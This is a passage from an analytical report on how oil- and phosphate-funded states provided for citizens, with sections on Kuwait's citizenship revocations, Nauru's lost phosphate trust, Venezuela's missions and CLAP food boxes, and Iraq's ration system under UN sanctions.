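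According to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, one aim of the policy is to save up to €17 billion by 2031. Spread over five years and 71,059 people, that would be about €48,000 per person a year. Kuwait's entire spending on salaries and subsidies is about $45,000 per citizen. Savings that large would therefore require many dependants to lose their benefits too, but the Cabinet has since let several of the largest groups keep their benefits.

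The emir and his minister have spoken far more about identity than about money. In March 2025 the emir prayed for Kuwait to return to its "native people". When a television host suggested that the campaign might shrink the population, the minister replied that its size did not matter as long as its members descended from native Kuwaitis. No available source establishes that the government set out to save money by reducing the number of citizens. The motive matters because a recovery in oil income might end a campaign meant to save money, but would give the government no reason to end one meant to decide who belongs.

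Few Kuwaitis have protested. Some told New Lines Magazine that people were afraid, and others that they had lost faith in the opposition's leaders. The government also publishes the names of those losing citizenship in batches, so most families keep their benefits each time and have a reason to stay quiet. The weekly announcements stopped when the war with Iran began in February 2026, which New Lines Magazine links to a softer official tone while everyone was under missile fire. Within days of the April ceasefire, the government revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people.

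## Nauru: phosphate wealth spent within a generation

Kuwait's elected assembly could obstruct the emir but not replace him. Voters in Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres and about 12,000 people, have more power. They elect a parliament that chooses the president, and there is no ruling family above it. They had these rights throughout the decades when their governments lost most of the national savings, so Nauru shows what votes can do for provision when the money that funds it disappears. Daily Sabah's *Nauru officially changes name to Republic of Naoero* reports that the country changed its official name in 2026, but the sources on its history use the older one.

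### What phosphate paid for

Much of Nauru's interior consisted of high-grade phosphate rock, a raw material for fertiliser. Under colonial rule, the British Phosphate Commissioners mined it and sold it cheaply to farmers in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. In 1963 Australian farmers were paying a third of the world price. The islanders won the full price that year, gained independence in 1968 and took control of the industry in 1970. The economist Helen Hughes negotiated the 1963 increase for them and later helped with their early investment plans. Her *From Riches to Rags* (2004) is therefore an opinionated participant's account, but it contains detailed figures.

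Nauruans paid no income tax. Their government provided schools and health care, sent students to boarding schools and universities in Australia, and ran an airline. Landowners also received royalties for the phosphate mined from their land. Workers from China and other Pacific islands did most of the mining, so Nauruans, like Gulf citizens, lived on an industry that hardly needed their labour. Many Nauruans worked for the state instead.

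Hughes estimated Nauru's phosphate income by multiplying each year's exports by the world price. On that basis, Nauru sold A$3.6 billion of phosphate between 1968 and 2001, in 2000 prices. A fifth of the total came in 1974 and 1975, when the price soared and Nauru's income per person was second only to Saudi Arabia's. Exports in 2001 were worth A$19 million, 95 per cent less than in 1974.

### How the trust lost its money

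Nauruans had known since the 1950s that the phosphate would run out. Their leaders wanted the country to live on investments afterwards, following Kuwait's example, so they put much of the revenue into the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, a group of funds that included one for the landowners.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | A$1.3 billion | Estimated value of the trust |
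| 2004 | A$300 million | Estimated value of the trust |
| August 2004 | A$30 million at most | Hughes's estimate of all communal assets after debts |
| February 2005 | US$63 million (about A$81 million) | What Nauru expected back from the sale of its Australian properties |
| 2013 to early 2016 | A$90 million | Payments to landowners from the trust's remaining assets |

The first two values are rough and come from the encyclopedia article *Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust*. Time's *Can Nauru Stay Afloat?* described the remaining sum as unknown in 2004. Hughes's estimate was probably too low, given the later payments. The 2005 figure is from RNZ's *Call for probe into Nauru demise* (2005), and the information on the landowners' payments is from the Asian Development Bank's *Report and Recommendation of the President to the Board of Directors* (2016).

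Property accounted for much of the loss. Nauru bought offices, hotels and land in Australia, the United States, the Philippines and across the Pacific. Hughes reports that sellers in Melbourne charged grossly inflated prices. Some of the buildings then fell into disrepair. In *Selling property assets best way for Nauru, say receivers* (2004), a receiver told RNZ that the Australian properties had not provided Nauruans with income for a long time.

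Other ventures lost money too. Nauru put $60 million into dubious bank instruments through an Australian law firm, one of whose partners disappeared with $6 million. It also spent $3 million on a London musical, which became famous but had little effect on its finances. The airline lost much more, between $40 million and $80 million a year according to an estimate cited by Hughes. Even the lower figure exceeds average annual phosphate export earnings in the 1990s, so the estimate may describe an earlier, busier period.

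When phosphate income fell, the government kept up its spending by borrowing against the trust's assets, which made the remaining savings much more fragile. Suppose a fund owns buildings worth A$300 million and owes A$236 million on them, which leaves A$64 million. If the buildings sell for 10 per cent less than expected, the fund loses A$30 million, nearly half of what it had left.

Nauru owed roughly that sum to the American lender GE Capital and failed to repay it. On 16 April 2004 receivers took over Nauru House, the trust's office tower in Melbourne, according to McAloon (2004) in *Vic*. Utrop's *Receivers move on Nauru assets* reports that they also seized hotels in Melbourne and Sydney and a Sydney shopping centre.

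Poor accounting made all this harder to detect. The trust's Australian secretary resigned in 1993, complaining that government bodies were draining its money and that it held too much foreign property. In a Supreme Court case published by the online law database PacLII, landowners sued the trust for statements of their own accounts for 2002 to 2005. In another case, *Joseph Barrot Harris and Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust*, a man claimed A$3.8 million in the Supreme Court of Nauru. Neither he nor the trust had noticed that it had already paid him A$2,925.20 of the original claim.

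### Unpaid wages and a failing bank

The government first fell behind on public wages in the 1990s. At the end of 2003 the government could not pay its staff for Christmas until Australia sent $1.2 million. By 2005 the state phosphate company had not paid its 1,500 workers for more than six months, according to Litwin's report for the Asian Development Bank, *Technical Assistance to Nauru for the Reform of the Nauru Phosphate Corporation* (2005).

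Nauruans could not rely on their savings either, because the state-owned Bank of Nauru often limited withdrawals to $100. Most Nauruans would not accept the bank's cheques, but the phosphate company, which also supplied electricity and water, had to. The government let public employees pay their bills with these cheques to make up for overdue salaries. The company could not use the cheques to buy fuel, which contributed to power cuts that often left households with only a few hours of electricity a day. Two decades later, the government's debt still included an estimated liability from the bank's liquidation.

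Litwin estimates that national income per person fell from US$2,000 in 2004 to about US$500 in 2005. Most households depended on a public wage and had few other ways to earn money, so people lost their pay and public services at the same time.

The collapse's effect on health and schooling is harder to isolate because both were already poor. Hughes reports that 40 per cent of the population had diabetes, which she attributes to poor diet and lack of exercise. She also reports that the elite sent its children to school abroad. The Asian Development Bank found some improvement between 2013 and 2015 but still considered health and education poor by international standards. About 24 per cent of people could not afford basic needs. In 2023, 25 of every thousand children died before the age of five, nearly three times the rate Oman had reached by 2010.

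### Exhaustion, mismanagement and weak oversight

The shrinking deposit explains why phosphate income fell, but not why the savings disappeared. Some phosphate also remained. Exports resumed in 2007, and in 2016 the Asian Development Bank expected the reserves to last up to 20 more years.

The scale of the mismanagement is clear from what Nauru could have saved. Hughes estimates that it would have accumulated more than A$8 billion if it had invested half its export income at a "conservative" 7 per cent a year. Her figures are adjusted for inflation, so this requires a return of 7 per cent above inflation, which is far from conservative. At 3 per cent, the same savings would have grown to about A$3.4 billion by 2001. If Nauru had invested only a quarter of its export income at that rate, it would have had A$1.7 billion, or more than A$140,000 for each inhabitant. That fund would have earned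 about A$52 million a year, slightly more than phosphate exports brought in during their best year from 1991 onwards.

Weak oversight allowed Nauru's fund to keep making bad investments for years. The receivers arrived more than a decade after the secretary's warning. According to Solomon Times's summary of a later Asian Development Bank report, a lack of accountability and transparency was central to the collapse.

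Hughes instead thinks the basic mistake was to pool the money, and that governments should have paid phosphate income to individual families and then taxed them. This would certainly have given politicians less to waste. But the phosphate belonged to landowners, whose holdings differed, so some Nauruans would have received much less than others. She also concedes that some families would have spent or lost their share.

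Individual claims eventually helped the landowners. Nauru's parliament dissolved the trust and distributed their fund under the *RONWAN Consolidation Act 2014*. The landowners could take the trust to court because they had a legal claim to a particular fund. Nauruans who had relied on public services or a government job had no comparable claim.

### Money from Australia

In 2001, before the receivers arrived, Australia began paying Nauru to hold asylum seekers who had tried to reach Australia by boat. Litwin credits this arrangement and foreign aid with preventing a complete economic collapse. The first centre operated until 2007, and Australia reopened it in 2012. In the three financial years to mid-2014, the economy grew by an average of 19.5 per cent a year and government revenue from domestic sources tripled.

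Nauru also earned revenue by selling fishing days to foreign fleets. It and seven other Pacific countries limit the number of days they sell, which raises the price of each. The Asian Development Bank expected fishing licences to supply 25 per cent of domestic revenue in the 2016 financial year, payments linked to the asylum centre 31 per cent, and phosphate less than 4 per cent.

Income from the centre depends on Australian policy. In 2023 Australia put the centre on standby but kept paying for it, and in 2024 it resumed sending people there. The IMF's *Republic of Nauru 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) estimates that the centre, which held just over 90 refugees, provided almost two-thirds of government revenue in the 2025 financial year. The centre's contribution was roughly A$190 million, or A$16,000 for each inhabitant. Foreign partners fund three-quarters of the budget. Taxes fell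 from 27 per cent of total revenue in 2021 to 12 per cent in 2025, so the government now depends even less on its own people for revenue.

Recent agreements have extended the arrangement. Under a treaty signed in December 2024, Australia promised A$100 million in budget support over five years and A$40 million for policing and security. It also helped bring an Australian bank to the island. In October 2025 the two governments signed a further agreement on the long-term resettlement of refugees, according to PINA's *Nauru, Australia sign $388 million deal for refugees long-term resettlement arrangement* (2025). Even if the $388 million is in Australian dollars, it is more than the Nauruan government spent in the whole 2025 financial year.

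Nauru's government has leverage over Australia, which needs its permission to process asylum seekers there. But it would lose most of that leverage, and most of its revenue, if an Australian government decided to process them elsewhere or stop sending them abroad.

### The trust fund of 2015

Nauru created a new savings fund in 2015 with safeguards designed to avoid the old trust's failures. Representatives of donor governments sit on its governing committee. The fund keeps its assets in Australia, where regulators supervise its bank, advisers and auditor. It must publish audited accounts, and nobody may borrow against its assets.

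By May 2025 the Intergenerational Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of Nauru held A$412 million, and its investments had earned an average of 8.7 per cent a year. Nauru has provided most of the contributions, including A$21.7 million of the A$29 million paid in during the 2024 financial year, according to the fund's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). The other donors have their own interests. Taiwan gave notice that it would withdraw its contributions, worth about A$40 million, after Nauru broke off relations with it.

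*Nauru leader says nation's future insured with growing trust fund* (Cagurangan, 2025) reports that President David Adeang, who chairs the fund, has said it secures the nation's future. The fund should reach A$700 million by 2033, and the IMF calculates that Nauru could then spend A$20–25 million a year without reducing the fund's real value. However, that would cover only 6 or 7 per cent of the government's 2025 spending. If Australia stopped paying, the fund could keep some schools and clinics open, but it could not maintain services at their present level.

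### What elections did and did not prevent

Elections did not stop Nauru's governments from spending the savings, and may have encouraged the spending. Parliament had 18 members, one for every 320 voters by Hughes's count. A member who found public jobs for 30 voters would have helped almost a tenth of his electorate, not counting their families. The public service peaked at 1,600 employees at the end of the 1990s, when mining was clearly running out. Voters who needed those wages had good reason to prefer a job now to savings later. Kuwait's assembly similarly protected current benefits at the expense of future citizens.

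Voters also lacked the information to judge what was happening, because accounts were years late. Ministers came from the same small parliament that was supposed to supervise them, and with six members in the Cabinet, a government needed only a few more votes for a majority. Parliament often replaced presidents, but Hughes argues that these contests were about personalities and incomes rather than policy.

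Voters did bring about a change of policy once the losses had become impossible to hide. In October 2004 they elected a reformist government with 16 of the 18 seats. It cut public wages to levels it could afford and reduced overstaffing. The cuts were painful but carried out peacefully. By then, though, voters could not recover the money that would have made them unnecessary.

Voters elsewhere have protected resource funds much better, notably in Alaska and Norway, so Nauru's losses do not show that voters will always spend what they control. Nauru's new fund relies heavily on outsiders, partly because local politics still favours spending. The Asian Development Bank noted in 2016 that demands for higher spending could reduce contributions to the fund, and it withheld a grant until the government had made its first payment. Nauruans can now read audited accounts of their savings but not of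 their largest source of income, because the two governments keep the terms of the asylum agreement confidential, and even the IMF has to estimate how much Nauru receives under it.

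## Venezuela: oil-funded welfare before and after the collapse

Venezuela has about 28.5 million people, far more than Nauru, but for forty years its voters had a kind of power similar to that of Nauru's voters. In 1958, after the fall of the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez, the main parties agreed to respect election results and share public posts. TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam, describes this as a pact to keep the country governable. Oil revenue paid for the pact. Governments kept petrol, food and imports cheap, and the two largest parties handed out jobs, housing and credit through the unions and peasant leagues they controlled.

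Output per worker fell by 32 per cent between 1978 and 1998, according to Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues' *The Price of Political Opposition* (2009), and the parties had less to hand out. In February 1989 the newly elected president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, raised petrol prices as part of an austerity programme, and bus drivers raised fares by more than he had allowed. Riots and looting spread from the outskirts of Caracas to other cities, and security forces killed hundreds of people.

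The rioters had no organisation that could take over the state, so Eibl and Hertog's argument implies that the riots should have had little lasting effect. The petrol price may be an exception. Hugo Chávez, an army officer who had tried to overthrow Pérez in 1992, won the presidency in 1998 and never raised the petrol price in 14 years in office. The memory of 1989 may explain this, although cheap petrol was also easy to keep while oil income was rising.

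### The missions and the fall in poverty

In December 2002 business groups, unions and much of the staff of PDVSA, the state oil company, went on strike to force Chávez out. The strike brought the economy to a standstill for two months, but Chávez stayed in power and dismissed about 18,000 oil workers. Oil workers do the one kind of work that an oil state cannot easily do without, but most of the PDVSA strikers lost that leverage when they lost their jobs.

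With PDVSA under his control, Chávez could spend its income without going through the normal budget. From mid-2003 the company paid for many of the new "missions", which offered literacy classes, clinics staffed by Cuban doctors and shops called Mercal that sold cheap food. In *Crude World*, Maass describes a model centre he visited in a poor district of Caracas in 2005. It had a clinic and cooperatives that made shoes and clothes. PDVSA had put more than $7 million into the centre, and a company manager helped run it.

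Official poverty roughly halved between 2003 and 2007, while the oil price rose steeply. Economists disagreed over how much credit the missions deserved. Francisco Rodríguez, a former chief economist of the Venezuelan legislature, pointed out in *Foreign Affairs* that health, education and housing took 25.12 per cent of the budget in Chávez's first eight years, compared with 25.08 per cent in the previous eight (quoted on the economics blog antidismal, 2008). Mark Weisbrot replied in *An Empty Research Agenda* that inequality had fallen substantially since the government took control of the oil industry. In *How Not to Defend the Revolution*, Rodríguez answered that Weisbrot's spending figures included large infrastructure projects, debt refinancing and military spending, and that his inequality figures left out households with no income.

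*Godzilla vs. Bambi* (Caracas Chronicles, 2008) reports that Rodríguez also thought the literacy campaign had taught at most about 50,000 people, a thirtieth of the 1.5 million the government claimed. In his most telling argument, he compared poverty reduction with economic growth. If incomes rise by 5 per cent and the poverty rate falls from 50 to 45 per cent, a drop of one tenth, then each 1 per cent of growth has reduced poverty by 2 per cent. Rodríguez calculated that each 1 per cent of growth reduced poverty less in Venezuela than it typically does in developing countries, which suggests that the missions added little to the effect of growth.

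His budget figures are less convincing. Oil revenue enlarged the budget, so a constant share of it meant much more money, and that share omits whatever PDVSA spent directly. The missions probably improved people's lives in ways the income poverty rate doesn't measure, such as by providing free clinics, but most of the fall in the rate seems to have come from the oil boom. The cause hardly affects how secure these gains were, because the same oil paid for both the growth and the clinics.

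### The price of signing a petition

The constitution that Chávez introduced in 1999 let voters petition to recall a president. His opponents tried twice, in November 2002 and February 2003, and failed on legal grounds. Nearly 3.5 million people signed a third petition between 28 November and 1 December 2003, giving their names, identity numbers and fingerprints. A billboard in Caracas carried the warning "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004 with 59 per cent.

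By then the signers' names were public. A pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, had posted them on his website, and the names from the third petition were also in a computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. Anyone who typed in an identity number could see whether that person had signed and whether they took part in several social programmes. After the vote the program circulated widely in government offices.

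To measure what signing cost people, Hsieh and colleagues (2011) matched the lists to the national household survey. They paired voters with survey respondents by district, date of birth and sex, inferring each voter's sex from the first name, and obtained a sample of about 146,000 people. They then estimated

Y = α·S + γₜ + βₜ·S + ε

Y is the logarithm of a person's earnings in year t, and S is 1 for signers and 0 for everyone else. The term α is the usual gap between the two groups, γₜ captures changes that affected everyone's earnings that year, and βₜ is the change in the gap. Before 2002, people who later signed earned 9.5 per cent more than others. If that gap shrank to 4.5 per cent, βₜ would be about minus 5 points.

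The gap barely changed until 2004 and then dropped.

| Outcome in 2005–06 | Change for signers relative to non-signers |
|---|---|
| Earnings, signers of any petition | −5% |
| Earnings, signers of the third petition | −9% |
| Earnings, signers of only the first or second | No significant change |
| Chance of having a job | −1.3 points (−1.5 in the 2009 version) |
| Chance of having a public job | −1.7 points, about a tenth of such jobs |
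| Chance of working informally | +2.8 points |

The difference in earnings between signers of different petitions is the best evidence that officials used the list. Signers of the first two also opposed Chávez, and their names had been online, but Maisanta did not mark them and their earnings held up. A general slump in the occupations or industries that opponents favoured doesn't explain the losses either, because the earnings of non-signers in the same lines of work did not slump.

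Some of the damage came too early for Maisanta to have caused it, however. Signers of the third petition had already lost about 3 per cent of their earnings in 2003–04, and signers in general had begun moving into informal work. Tascón's website or private employers might account for that. Nobody observed an official looking up a name and dismissing someone. When Hsieh and colleagues surveyed 1,248 people in 2008, about 10 per cent of those who had changed jobs since 2002 said politics had played a part. The study also leaves out people who wanted to sign but were too afraid, and it does not test whether signers lost their places in the missions, although Maisanta showed who was enrolled in them.

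Venezuelans could still vote by secret ballot, but to force a recall vote they had to identify themselves. Because the state was a major employer, this meant giving their names to a government that could punish them.

### Food boxes and the Homeland Card

Nicolás Maduro succeeded Chávez in 2013, about a year before the oil price fell. Holding down food prices for everyone became too expensive, and in April 2016 his government began selling subsidised food packages through Local Committees of Supply and Production (CLAP, from the Spanish initials). Iraq's government had earlier used rations to exert control.

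Political or social movements allied with the government appoint four of each committee's nine members and the militia appoints another, which gives the ruling party's allies a majority. Rodríguez (2024) explains in *How Clientelism Works* that the committee counts the families in its area, collects the food packages under military escort from a depot, and passes them to neighbours who each serve no more than 15 families. These neighbours cannot see how the families vote, but they will usually know who went to an opposition rally.

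In 2017 the government added the Homeland Card, an electronic identity card linked to records of pensions, public housing, health care and cash payments. During the regional elections that October, it set up "Red Points" beside polling stations, where people could renew the card. Penfold (2018), in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*, reports that staff at some of them kept people's cards until they had voted. Organisers could also see who had not yet come, and call them. In a telephone survey of 1,200 people by a team working for the opposition, 31 per cent of opposition supporters said they held the card and had voted for the government. Some may have changed their minds for other reasons, such as anger at American sanctions or at street protests.

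Maduro made the exchange of benefits for votes explicit at a rally in 2018, when he spoke of a prize for cardholders who voted and told the crowd, "You give, I give." He later withdrew the promise, which would have broken the law against buying votes. Officials have always denied distributing food on political grounds.

The programme's recipients far outnumbered its supporters. In 2025, 81.7 per cent of households received CLAP food, including 63 per cent of those that were not poor and 87 per cent of the extremely poor, according to the ENCOVI household survey, cited by EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. A Catholic university in Caracas runs the survey because official statistics are lacking. Deliveries were irregular, though. Only 38 per cent of households reported a monthly box in 2020, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Freedom of Choice Starts at the Stomach* (2021).

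The boxes were also cheap to provide. Rodríguez puts the subsidy at $854 million in 2021, or 8 per cent of central government spending. That is about $30 per Venezuelan for the year. The state had stopped trying to keep most prices low and instead supplied a small benefit that local party workers could deliver late or not at all.

### Whom the boxes were for

Surveys regularly find that government supporters depend more on CLAP food boxes. According to CSIS's *The Maduro Diet*, 83 per cent of pro-Maduro voters called CLAP their main source of food, compared with 14 per cent of independents. This gap does not prove that the government favoured its supporters when handing out boxes. Suppose it offers a box to all 100 families in a street in return for their support. The 40 families who already support it lose nothing by accepting, so they all do, while only 20 of the other 60 agree. Two thirds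 of the recipients are then existing supporters, even though every family received the same offer.

Rodríguez avoided this problem by studying Barinas, Chávez's home state. The opposition appeared to have won the governorship there in November 2021, but the Supreme Court unexpectedly ordered a new election for 9 January 2022. The neighbouring state of Apure, which resembles Barinas in income, schooling and services, had no second vote. Rodríguez used a survey of 2,500 heads of household to compare how deliveries changed in the two states.

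Between the two elections, the odds of receiving at least one package were 3.9 times higher in Barinas than they would otherwise have been. For a family with a 50 per cent chance of getting one, that raises the chance to about 80 per cent. People who had backed a third party in November received about 26 per cent more packages than government voters, after Rodríguez adjusted for other differences. People who identified with no political group, half of whom had abstained, gained less than government supporters.

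The result is less certain for the whole population than for third-party voters. In the raw data, the share of all families receiving boxes rose less in Barinas than in Apure before the new election, and the estimate relies partly on how sharply that share fell in Barinas afterwards. Respondents were also recalling deliveries from up to five months earlier.

Even so, having a vote evidently brought more food to people who might change theirs, though only for seven weeks, after which deliveries dropped. It did very little for people who were not expected to vote. Despite the extra boxes, the government's candidate lost by 14 points. If this pattern held elsewhere, the idea that shrinking provision went to buy loyalty is only half right, because loyal voters were the ones whose support the government least needed to buy.

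### How the income disappeared

Swissinfo's *El 55% de la población en Venezuela vive en "pobreza multidimensional"* reports that the economy shrank for eight years after 2014 and lost 80 per cent of its output. Oil production fell from roughly 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015 to about half a million in 2020. In the ENCOVI surveys, income poverty peaked at 92.9 per cent in 2019–20, then fell to 82.8 per cent of households in 2023 and 68.5 per cent in 2025. Extreme poverty fell from 50.5 per cent in 2023 to 31.7 per cent in 2025. According to El Tiempo's *Más de 50% de los hogares son pobres*, the survey's explanation for the decline in poverty is renewed growth and the gradual removal of economic controls.

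The fall in the oil price explains how the crisis began but not how severe it became. Saudi Arabia and Oman faced the same prices and lost far less. By 2018 the oil price had more than doubled from its low in early 2016, yet Venezuela was producing little more than half as much oil as in 2015.

Venezuela's production problems had older causes. PDVSA lost much of its expertise in the dismissals of 2003, and the money it spent on social missions was not available for maintaining wells. Price and currency controls discouraged other production, and when revenue fell, the government printed money to cover its deficits. The economy had already contracted by roughly a third before the United States barred the government and PDVSA from new borrowing on American markets in August 2017. A ban on oil sales to the United States followed in January 2019.

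The argument over sanctions depends largely on how much oil Venezuela would have produced without them. Critics of the sanctions compare Venezuela with Colombia, where output had been falling at a similar rate until mid-2017 and then steadied while Venezuela's plunged. If Colombia is a fair guide, the financial sanctions did enormous damage. But in November 2017, only three months after those sanctions began, Maduro put a general with no oil experience in charge of PDVSA and had many of its managers arrested. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the sanctions from the effects of this purge. Sanctions cannot have caused the first three years of the collapse. They very probably made the later years worse, but the evidence does not show exactly how much.

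More than 8 million people left, according to Ámbito's *Venezuela*. That is over a fifth of those who would otherwise live there. Their departure reduced the number of claimants, though nothing indicates that the government planned it. Kuwait's rulers had to revoke people's citizenship to do the same. At $30 a person, food boxes for the emigrants would have cost about $240 million a year, or about 2 per cent of central government spending. The government presumably saved more on schools, hospitals and pensions. The political benefit may have been greater still, because most emigrants could no longer vote or protest, and many sent money to relatives whom the state was failing to support. The country also lost workers it needed for its recovery.

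### Provision since Maduro's removal

American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In February the local press reported that she had scrapped seven social programmes and agencies, according to Menéame's *El Gobierno interino de Venezuela desmonta programas chavistas* (2026).

She never announced an end to the food boxes. NTN24's *Se acabó la fulana CLAP para siempre* reports that they arrived later and later from August 2025 and stopped altogether in early 2026. They became scarce, but families in Caracas and La Guaira were still buying them in January and February, according to Noticias 24 Carabobo's *Este es el precio de la bolsa Clap en febrero 2026* (2026). 2001online's *Conoce el precio* reports that on 5 May residents of Petare, a poor district of greater Caracas, paid 400 bolívares for 18 items. That was less than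 a dollar but three times the monthly minimum wage, which the government has frozen at 130 bolívares since 2022.

In October Delcy Rodríguez ordered officials to raise the number of families receiving CLAP food to four million and the number of children receiving school meals from 2.5 million to four million, according to La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez activa plan "Venezuela Alimenta" para alcanzar el hambre cero* (2026). ENCOVI counted 7.63 million households that received CLAP food in 2025, so even her target is only about half that number. The government also sells food through some 250 Mercal-type shops. Corredor's *717.459 toneladas de alimentos se han distribuido en 2026* (2026) reports the state news agency's figure of 717,459 tonnes of food distributed in the year to early August, which is about 25 kilograms a person but doesn't show who received the food.

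Cash has replaced some of the food. In April the government raised the minimum monthly income of public employees and pensioners from about $190 to $240, according to WTOP News' *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia incremento del ingreso mínimo integral a US$ 240* (2026). Basic goods for a family of five cost almost $700. Of the $240, 27 cents was the minimum wage and the rest was bonuses for people registered on the Patria System, the platform behind the Homeland Card. EUAA notes that the registered owner of the platform's website is the ruling party, not a government agency.

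Bonuses are easier to withdraw than wages. Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela Increases 'Economic War' Bonus by 25% Ahead of May Day* explains that they do not count towards holiday pay, seniority or retirement benefits. It also describes a March increase of $30 a month for active public workers, which followed a one-off sale of fuel oil for $300 million. That sale would cover the increase for about 3 million public workers for a little over three months. Runrun.es' *Siete de cada diez hogares venezolanos siguen siendo pobres* (2026) includes a projection that prices could rise by 387 per cent over the year.

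Some Venezuelans were also relieved to lose the boxes. In June, El Tiempo's *Fin del Clap deja a los jefes de calle sin el chantaje* reported that the street-level organisers who had controlled deliveries were moving into the ruling party's local committees. A woman in Miranda state recalled that many organisers had threatened to cut people off for criticising the government, or just for complaining that the food was spoiled. Readers were glad that these neighbours had lost their hold over them, although the food had gone too. In November, the opposition leader María Corina Machado promised farmers that her government would abolish CLAP for good and that families would buy what they liked with decent wages.

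## Iraq: food rations under UN sanctions

Iraqi exiles once attacked Saddam Hussein's food ration much as Machado attacks CLAP. Fadhil Jawad, a Dawa Party politician, recalled in 2008 that his party had accused Saddam of feeding Iraqis "like animals". After the American invasion of 2003, the party came to lead the government, found that people still needed the ration, and kept it, according to Common Dreams (2008). Iraq still distributes the ration 23 years after Saddam lost power.

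Saddam's government created the food ration within weeks of losing its oil income. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned Iraqi oil sales and almost all other trade. The embargo exempted essential food and medicines, as The World Today's *Iraq* (1998) notes. But without oil sales Iraq had little money to buy them, and it imported roughly 70 per cent of its food, according to *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017).

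### How the ration worked

Saddam ordered his trade minister, Mohammed Mehdi Saleh, to ration whatever food was left. Saleh said in The Seattle Times' *Food for thought* (2003) that he thought government distribution centres would produce long queues, and that giving merchants large stocks to hand out would end in chaos. His ministry instead printed ration books and signed up 50,000 private shopkeepers as agents. The shopkeepers collected sacks of food from state warehouses and sold each household in their neighbourhood a fixed monthly share for a nominal price.

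Rationing began in Baghdad on 1 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Starting to Feel Pinch of Sanctions* (1990) reported that men from the ruling Baath Party knocked on doors that weekend to tell people what they could buy and where. The country still had enough food for at least three months. Most analysts in the city saw the rationing more as proof of how efficiently the party could conserve supplies than as a sign of shortage.

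The ration system depended on a computerised register of every household, which clerks updated by adding newborns and removing the dead. One Baghdad office supplied 1,655 shops that served more than a million people, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraq prepares for war with food handouts*. Each shop had about 600 customers on average, few enough for an agent to know most of them by sight.

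By early 2003 Esther Yawo, a mother in Baghdad, was paying 60 cents a month for rations for her family of five. They received 82 kilograms of flour, rice, sugar, oil, pulses and tea, along with 16 bars of soap. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait, her husband had earned about $140 a month as a teacher, and the family had eaten meat every day. Inflation had since made most public salaries nearly worthless. The rations kept their value because they came as goods rather than dinars.

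### What the Oil-for-Food Programme changed

For the first six years the ration was too small to live on. It supplied about 1,275 calories per person a day, half of what nutritionists recommended. MERIP's *Intervention, Sovereignty and Responsibility* (1995) reports that the government cut it by an average of 40 per cent in September 1994, after the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had already described "pre-famine conditions" that year. Families had to buy the rest of their food at market prices, grow it or go without.

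The sanctions caused this shortage, but Saddam's government prolonged it. In 1991 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell a limited amount of oil for food and medicine, with the UN controlling the money. Saddam refused, saying this would violate Iraq's sovereignty. The Council made a new offer in Resolution 986 of April 1995, and Iraq and the UN took another year to agree on terms. Oil exports resumed in December 1996, and the first food arrived the following March.

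Under this Oil-for-Food Programme, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account held by the UN. Iraq chose its suppliers, and the UN paid them after approving the contracts. From December 2000 the programme spent 59 per cent of the revenue on supplies for the centre and south of the country and 13 per cent on the three Kurdish provinces in the north. Another 25 per cent compensated victims of the invasion of Kuwait, and the rest covered UN costs. The government distributed the food in the centre and south, and UN agencies distributed it in the north. The Council raised the limit on oil sales in February 1998 and removed it in December 1999, according to MERIP's *Iraqi Food Security in Hands of Occupying Powers* (2003).

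The ration grew to about 2,200 calories a day by 2002, on the UN's figures. The Yawos' groceries offer a rough check. They come to 16.3 kilograms a person each month, and dry staples contain about 3,600 calories a kilogram:

16.3 × 3,600 ÷ 30 ≈ 1,960 calories a day

Cooking oil contains more than twice as much energy by weight, so the UN's figure is plausible. The food cost about $3.6 billion a year, or $11 a month for each Iraqi.

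Saddam gave up very little to provide the rations. The ruler in the opening section's calculation pays for benefits with money he could otherwise have kept, but Saddam could not legally spend the UN account on his army or palaces. He could, however, collect kickbacks. For example, a company could sell Iraq $100 worth of wheat, collect $110 from the UN account, and return $10 to the Iraqi government in cash. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in October 2005 that Iraq had taken about $1.5 billion from suppliers this way, and another $229 million in surcharges on oil.

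Together these came to less than 3 per cent of the $64 billion of oil sold under the programme. Iraq earned far more, about $11 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme. But the kickbacks gave the government a reason to import more food and to prefer suppliers who paid bribes over those who sold good rice.

### Rations as a means of control

The ration made Iraqis more dependent on the government that the sanctions were meant to weaken. According to MERIP, UN planners judged in December 2002 that most of the population relied on the state for most or all of its basic needs. The UN considered the ration system the largest and most efficient of its kind. Because Iraqis needed the food, an official who could stop it had great power over them.

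In December 1998, Richard Downes reported for The Independent on rationing in Saddam City, a poor district of Baghdad. Mahmood, a street vendor, told Downes that he would lose his ration card for any sign of disobedience. He had to collect his food on a fixed day or lose it. Families could collect only in the home district of the head of the household, so anyone who moved away to hide or to organise gave up their food. Civil servants received extra rations, and some sold them. One seller, a Baath Party member, regularly filled out a political report on everyone he knew, including the people who bought his rice.

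Mahmood's fear is not evidence of how often officials actually took cards away. But they did withhold food from the Kurdish north. After Kurdish rebels won control of much of it in 1991, the government stopped paying its employees there and imposed an embargo that cut off most of the region's rations and fuel. Human Rights Watch documented that officials confiscated the ration cards of Kurds and other minorities they expelled from the oil city of Kirkuk. Joseph Sassoon and other historians who have used the Baath Party's papers also describe officials withholding rations from deserters and their families.

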